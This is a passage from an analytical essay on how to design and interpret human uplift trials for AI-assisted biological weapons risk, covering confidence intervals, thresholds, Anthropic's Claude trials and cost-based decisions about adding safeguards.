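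The same work offers a template for stating a result that requires the population, task, comparison, period and an interval. For the Active Site trial, the statement might read: "Among novices attempting three laboratory tasks over eight weeks, access to mid-2025 models changed the share who completed all three by −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −9.9 to 6.9), compared with internet access alone." Unlike "no significant uplift", this wording shows that the study can't exclude a gain of 6 points.

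For a study of around 100 people, a composite of the tasks will often be a better primary endpoint than end-to-end success, because it has a reasonable chance of detecting a moderate gain. The researchers should still publish the number of people who finished every task. The composite can mislead if most of the gain comes from steps that an attacker could already manage, so the report has to explain how the composite relates to the threat. Paskov and colleagues list this problem as a threat to validity, noting that outcome measures may capture only some of the pathways that matter for the decision.

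Not everyone agrees that uplift studies need a primary endpoint. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* prefers description to hypothesis testing, arguing that regulators and designers are not currently making a single go or no-go decision. But Amazon used its results in decisions about deployment, and when a study informs such decisions, readers need to know which result the researchers had committed to beforehand. Most of the list is descriptive anyway, and counts and intervals are useful even to readers who don't use p-values.

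Secrecy is a harder problem. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers, three were not expected to be published because of commercial or security concerns, and published studies often leave out details of their methods for safety reasons. A developer may have good reason to withhold the instructions for a dangerous task, but an attacker would probably learn little from the fact that 14 of 20 people completed "task C" with a model and 8 of 20 completed it without one.

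## From mixed results to a risk judgement

Judging risk from a study requires comparing the uplift with a threshold, such as the smallest uplift of concern. At a 5% error rate, a study rules the danger in if the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit for uplift is above the threshold. It rules the danger out if the one-sided 95% upper limit is below the threshold, but many studies do neither.

The table applies this to the example suite's average gain of 20 points. The last column assumes that the same 40 people did all eight tasks and that the correlation between the estimates is 0.3.

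| Threshold for the average gain | Different people did each task (limits 11 and 29 points) | The same people did every task (limits 5 and 35 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | Ruled in | Undecided |
| 15 points | Undecided | Undecided |
| 30 points | Ruled out | Undecided |

The results for individual tasks are even less conclusive. None of the eight rules out a 15-point gain. Task A's result, with a lower limit of 15.3 points, would narrowly support a gain of at least 15 points, but only for someone who had chosen task A before seeing the results.

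### Tests that can only rule out

Some tests can provide evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but can't show that it has one. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a suite of AI research tasks of this kind. A model that failed them probably lacked skills it would need to speed up AI research dramatically. Recent models exceed nearly all the suite's thresholds, and Anthropic says that the suite therefore "no longer provides evidence" that a model falls short. But passing the tasks doesn't show that a model can speed up research dramatically.

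The same has happened with biology benchmarks. Luca Righetti, who co-authored the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, points out in his February 2026 post for METR that companies used to rule out risks partly because models did worse than experts on these benchmarks. Models now beat experts on most of them, so companies can no longer rely on that argument. But high scores don't show that a novice with a model could do the laboratory work.

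In a suite with mixed results, one failure can matter more than several successes if it shows that almost nobody can complete a step that attackers can't avoid.

### Claude Opus 4 and its two thresholds

In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. (OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 is not in the comparison.) In this trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 gives these results:

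| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 25% ± 13% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic's threat analysis had produced two thresholds. Risk would remain acceptable at a ratio of 2.8 or less, and a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. The result for Opus 4 was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic decided it was too close to rule the danger out.

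The small group sizes support this decision. Anthropic doesn't explain the ± figures in its description of the trial, but the interval for Opus 4 includes 2.8 under any usual interpretation. The next table assumes nine people per group.

| If ± means | 95% interval for Opus 4 | 95% interval for Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| Half a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
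| One standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 was below the level of concern. The trial supports this conclusion only on the first reading. Its participants also used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the released one. Anthropic also relied on other tests, in which Sonnet 4 did clearly worse than Opus 4.

The trial could not have reached the upper threshold. Because the control group scored 25%, even perfect plans from everyone with a model would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, it was also impossible to meet, since the largest possible difference was 0.75. With that control score, the trial could have ruled out the danger or left the question open, but it could not have confirmed the danger.

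### Conflicting tests and a precaution

The trial was one of several tests relevant to the same decision, and they disagreed.

| Test | Stated threshold | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons planning trial | Ratio of 2.8 (acceptable) and 5 (significant risk) | 2.53 |
| First virology design task | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% |
| Second virology design task | The same | 72% |
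| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above it |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Evading safety screening | A complete working design | None |
| Laboratory knowledge questions | Human level on all four parts | Three of four |

Opus 4 clearly crossed two of the seven thresholds, so a simple majority of the results would have supported releasing it with the usual protections. Anthropic gave less weight to two of the tests. It considered the image questions saturated, because an earlier Claude model had already beaten the experts, and it thought human grading made the knowledge questions unreliable. One of these tests had suggested danger and the other had suggested safety, so discounting both didn't obviously favour either conclusion.

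Biosecurity experts who questioned the model also reported mixed results. They found that it substantially increased risk in some parts of the process but made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft of the model, although it had not determined whether the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, its policy requires stricter protections when a model reaches a threshold or when the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below one. Anthropic said it might later remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them.

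This policy puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe, so a mixed result leads to more protection. The policy doesn't improve the tests, however. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote Anthropic's description of the step as "precautionary and provisional" and ask whether such tests measure a model's potential to help amateurs develop biological weapons.

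OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025. As a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having "High" capability in biology under its safety framework, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

### Anthropic's decisions in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. CB-2 covers novel weapons. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, notes that the company's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk.

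The Mythos Preview card reports a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training wrote a protocol for difficult virus work. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, and their protocols were better than those of the 6 people in the control group by a statistically significant margin. But Anthropic had decided that only an average below 1.8 would be notable. Reporting only the improvement or only the missed threshold would have misled readers.

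A second trial summarized its results differently. Ten biologists used Mythos Preview to try to design a catastrophic biological scenario, and Anthropic would have considered even one plan notable if graders judged it both substantially uplifted by the model and credibly executable. No plan met both criteria. Looking for one success makes sense when one success could be disastrous, but ten attempts are too few to show that successes are rare, because the true success rate could still be as high as 26%.

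Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview passed CB-1, and applied strong safeguards anyway. It concluded that the model did not pass CB-2, mainly because experts found weaknesses in its scientific reasoning and strategic judgement. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5, but called it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. Anthropic released that model in two forms. The one for general use, Fable 5, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology (Anthropic, 2026).

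The evidence on Mythos 5.1, in a September 2026 system card from Anthropic, was mixed again.

| Evidence | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|
| Two virology design tasks | 81% and 87%, both above the 80% benchmark |
| Virology questions with images | 58%, against an expert average of 22% |
| Evading safety screening | Below the level of concern |
| Ratings by biology experts | Median uplift of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 |
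| Ratings by three chemistry experts | Two compared it to a knowledgeable expert, and one gave it 0 |
| Specialists and generalists, all with the model | Graders could not reliably tell their work apart |

Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 and judged that it had not crossed CB-2. It called the automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for the decision, and gave more weight to experts' reports of problems such as unoriginal ideas, overoptimistic plans and mistakes only a specialist would notice. It still applied the expanded safeguards it had chosen for Mythos 5.

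Every team in the last row had the model, so the comparison tests whether specialists still have an advantage when everyone has it, and can't measure uplift. The two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams. But with so few teams, the one-sided p-value would have been 0.10 even if both specialist teams had beaten all three generalist teams. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the model replaces specialists.

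*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably does not cross CB-2, but objects that the decision depends on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts. It also notes that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk, although METR had assessed the model's ability to do AI research. The second objection seems stronger to me, because a small panel is more trustworthy when someone without a stake in the release has checked its work.

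Anthropic doesn't run an uplift trial for every model. It says it may omit them for models that don't push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. The contents list of the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 shows only automated tests under chemical and biological results. Skipping a trial is reasonable for one model that is weaker than its predecessor. It would be riskier over a long series of models, each slightly better than the last, because the total improvement could be large even if no single step prompts a new trial.

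### A decision on the example suite

A result can be undecided, but a developer still has to either add safeguards or release the model without them. Suppose that missing a real danger costs 20 times as much as adding a needless safeguard. If p is the probability that uplift exceeds the threshold, the expected costs are

without safeguards: 20 × p

with safeguards: 1 × (1 − p).

Safeguards are the cheaper choice when p is above 1/21, or about 5%.

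Finding p requires a prior. The simplest is a flat prior, which treats every possible average gain as equally plausible before the study. The probability that the average gain exceeds a threshold T is then

p = 1 − Φ((T − 20)/SE),

where SE is 5.3 points if different people did each task and 9.3 if the same people did them all.

| Threshold | Who did the tasks | p | Expected cost without safeguards | Expected cost with safeguards |
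|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | Different people | 83% | 16.5 | 0.2 |
| 15 points | The same people | 70% | 14.1 | 0.3 |
| 30 points | Different people | 3% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 30 points | The same people | 14% | 2.8 | 0.9 |

The estimated gain is 20 points in both cases, so the developer should add safeguards in either case if the threshold is 15 points. If the threshold is 30 points, the decision depends on who did the tasks, solely because the uncertainty is wider in one case.

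With a significance test, a less precise study is more likely to find "no significant uplift", which a developer can cite as a reason to do nothing. In the cost calculation, less precision gives the developer more reason to add safeguards, because it makes a large uplift harder to rule out.

The calculation also puts an upper limit on the value of further research. In the last row, adding safeguards has an expected cost of 0.9. A perfect study would reduce that to zero by showing whether they were needed, since the calculation ignores the cost of needed safeguards. A larger trial is therefore worth at most 0.9 times the cost of a needless safeguard, and less if the model is available without safeguards while the trial runs.

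The judgement depends heavily on three assumptions, one of which is how much worse a missed danger is than a needless safeguard. With a 30-point threshold, if different people did each task, safeguards are worthwhile when a missed danger is more than about 33 times as bad. If the same people did all the tasks, it only has to be more than 6 times as bad.

The result also depends on the prior. Someone who expected little uplift might start with a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The probability of an average gain above 30 points would then be 0.1% or 0.2%, and safeguards would not be worthwhile in either case. The probability of a gain above 15 points would still be 55% or 26%, so the decision at that threshold would stay the same.

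The calculation also treats uplift of 29 points as harmless and uplift of 31 as a disaster. If harm rises in proportion to uplift, only the expected gain matters. With a flat prior, that gain is 20 points whoever did the tasks, so the extra uncertainty would make no difference. The uncertainty matters when harm rises faster than uplift or there is a real tipping point. A developer who uses a threshold should be able to explain why harm would increase sharply there.

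The reasoning above concerns the average gain, but if help with task A alone could enable an attack, the developer should use the probability for that task. In the earlier partial pooling calculations, the chance that task A's gain exceeds 30 points was 3% if the true gains were all equal, and at least 10% under every other assumption about how much they vary. With the same cost ratio, the developer would apply safeguards under nearly all of these assumptions.

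### Who sets the costs and the threshold

Statistics can't determine how bad a missed danger would be, and at present developers mostly decide this for themselves. Anthropic derived the ratios of 2.8 and 5 for the Opus 4 trial from its threat analysis. It withholds some of its other thresholds and results from the public but shares the complete assessment with outside testing partners. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination.

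Developers know their models best, but a missed danger would mostly harm other people. A needless safeguard annoys the developer's own customers, including scientists whose legitimate questions the model refuses. Suppose a missed danger does 20 times as much harm to society as a needless safeguard, but the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm from a missed danger. The developer's own ratio would then be 2, and it would add safeguards only if p were above 33%. In the last row of the table, p is 14%, so the developer would release the model without safeguards even though society would be better off with them.

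The meaning of a threshold can also change after the results are in. In April 2026 Anthropic defined CB-2 as the ability to "significantly help" certain attackers cause harm far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19. It acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such help by making people more productive. It said it had not meant this and would probably revise the wording. By September the definition had become the ability to replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier.

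The new definition is clearer, and Anthropic explained the problem openly. But a company that interprets its threshold after testing a model has the same freedom as a researcher who chooses the smallest uplift of concern after seeing the interval. An outside body could limit this freedom by approving the threshold and the cost ratio before the tests begin.

### How much the laboratory null should lower risk estimates

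Thresholds for a study are useful only if its results are evidence about real attacks. The two findings hardest to reconcile are that models helped novices greatly on the written benchmarks in the study by Zhang and colleagues, but produced no significant gain in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

One view is that the laboratory result should lower estimates of risk, because it is closer to the real work. Active Site says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". Righetti goes further and calls it very informative, because it surprised most of the experts and forecasters and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat.

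How far someone should lower them depends on what they expected. The next table compares how well different hypotheses predict the number of people who completed the core sequence (5 of 76 without models and 4 of 77 with them). Each hypothesis is given the control rate that fits it best.

| Hypothesis | How many times more probable the result is if models made no difference |
|---|---|
| Models double the success rate | 2.6 |
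| Models add 15 percentage points (the overall forecast) | About 850 |

Someone who thought beforehand that a doubling and no effect were equally likely should still put the probability of a doubling at 28%. Someone who had feared that models would let large numbers of novices succeed should lower their estimate a lot, while someone who had feared a small increase in a rare event should hardly change theirs.

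Anthropic's laboratory pilot also found no evidence of uplift, but its tasks left little room for improvement. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that eight people tried basic laboratory procedures in 2024, some with Claude and some with only the internet, and that all of them did surprisingly well. By contrast, the later trial had too few successes on its main outcome to compare the groups. Summarizing both as "two laboratory studies found no uplift" would hide this difference.

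Anthropic took the pilot as a hint that hands-on skill might be less of an obstacle than many people think. The low success rates in the larger trial weaken that suggestion for harder tasks, although bad advice from the models caused some of the failures.

### How trial participants differ from attackers

Even a precise trial measures uplift only for its own participants under its own conditions. Because of several features of the Active Site trial, real-world uplift could be larger or smaller than the trial measured.

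| Feature of the trial | How it could affect the results |
|---|---|
| Many participants used the models poorly | Uplift would be larger for skilled users |
| Participants had eight weeks and worked alone | A patient attacker with help might succeed more often, with or without a model |
| Researchers supplied the laboratory and materials | Success rates were probably higher than an attacker's would be |
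| The models had no safeguards | The public versions would probably help less |
| The models dated from mid-2025 | Newer models may help more |

Righetti gives an example of poor use: about 40% of participants never uploaded an image to a model, although a photograph might have helped it identify what was going wrong. He adds that other companies can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. He therefore thinks a trial may underestimate what a model can do in the world, but he also says nobody yet knows whether such trials give estimates that are too low or too high.

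Positive results tend to stay relevant for longer than null results as models improve. If a mid-2025 model clearly helped novices to complete a dangerous task, a better model from late 2026 would probably help them at least as much. But a null result for the older model can't rule out uplift from the newer one. No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published, so people judging current models have to combine an old trial with newer benchmark scores and expert opinion.

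### Novices or experts

Some people who work on biosecurity think novice uplift is the wrong thing to measure. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they are likely to benefit from a new model first. By the time a trial finds that novices can do the work, people with some training may have been getting dangerous help for a long time. Some past biological attackers also had scientific training.

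The main argument for studying novices is that there are far more of them than experts. Suppose there are 1,000 novices for every expert, and both are equally likely to attempt an attack. Raising the novices' success rate by 1 percentage point would produce 10 extra successes for every 1,000 who tried, while raising the expert's by 30 points would produce only 0.3 for the one expert. Experts would matter more only if they were over 33 times as likely to try, or if each of their successes did over 33 times as much harm.

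But a realistic trial could measure a 30-point gain among experts, whereas a 1-point gain among novices is far too small to measure. The argument from numbers may be right about where the risk lies, but a novice trial could still miss it. Expert trials may give an earlier warning, even to someone who worries mostly about novices.

In expert trials, small groups are hard to compare because experts differ much more from one another than novices do. Having each expert work on similar tasks with and without a model would help. Righetti also warns that expert teams are harder to recruit, and that success is harder to define when the task is to design something new. He wants researchers to start piloting expert trials now.

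In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic considers uplift limited for attackers who couldn't otherwise make weapons, but says it is uncertain about uplift for those who already have expertise. A null result in novices doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

### Regular trials and a portfolio of evidence

Righetti's main proposal is to run large randomised trials about every six months, separately from the release of any one model. A trial takes many weeks, while companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Each trial could test several models and check whether benchmark scores predict what people can do. Developers would then use the benchmarks to assess models released between trials.

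He limits this to releases that a developer can partly reverse. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, a company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards. It can't do that once people have downloaded the model. The plan also fails if the danger would be intolerable even for the few months until the next trial.

Regular trials would not quickly solve the problem of small samples. To detect a doubling of the odds on the Active Site trial's main outcome, researchers would need to combine four trials of that size. That would take around two years at Righetti's pace, and the models would have changed several times by then. The trials would be more useful for detecting large gains, such as the 15-point increase he gives as an example. The first trial has already helped with this by showing how few novices succeed without a model.

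Righetti calls trials perhaps "first among equals" and wants policymakers to look at the whole portfolio of evidence. That is sensible, but a portfolio gives a developer more results to choose from when the results conflict. The Opus 4 tests could have supported either decision if Anthropic had not already set a policy for what to do when it was unsure. Developers who use a portfolio need a similar rule. They also need to state in advance which tests can rule a danger in, which can only rule it out, and how old a result can be before it no longer counts.

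He also urges companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because reliable ones take months to develop. Early use lets developers find weaknesses and reduce the number of harmless scientific questions that the model refuses. If better safeguards halved the harm from a false alarm, a missed danger would be 40 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 20, and the developer should act when the probability of danger is above about 2.4%. Even the 3% case in the example suite would then justify safeguards.
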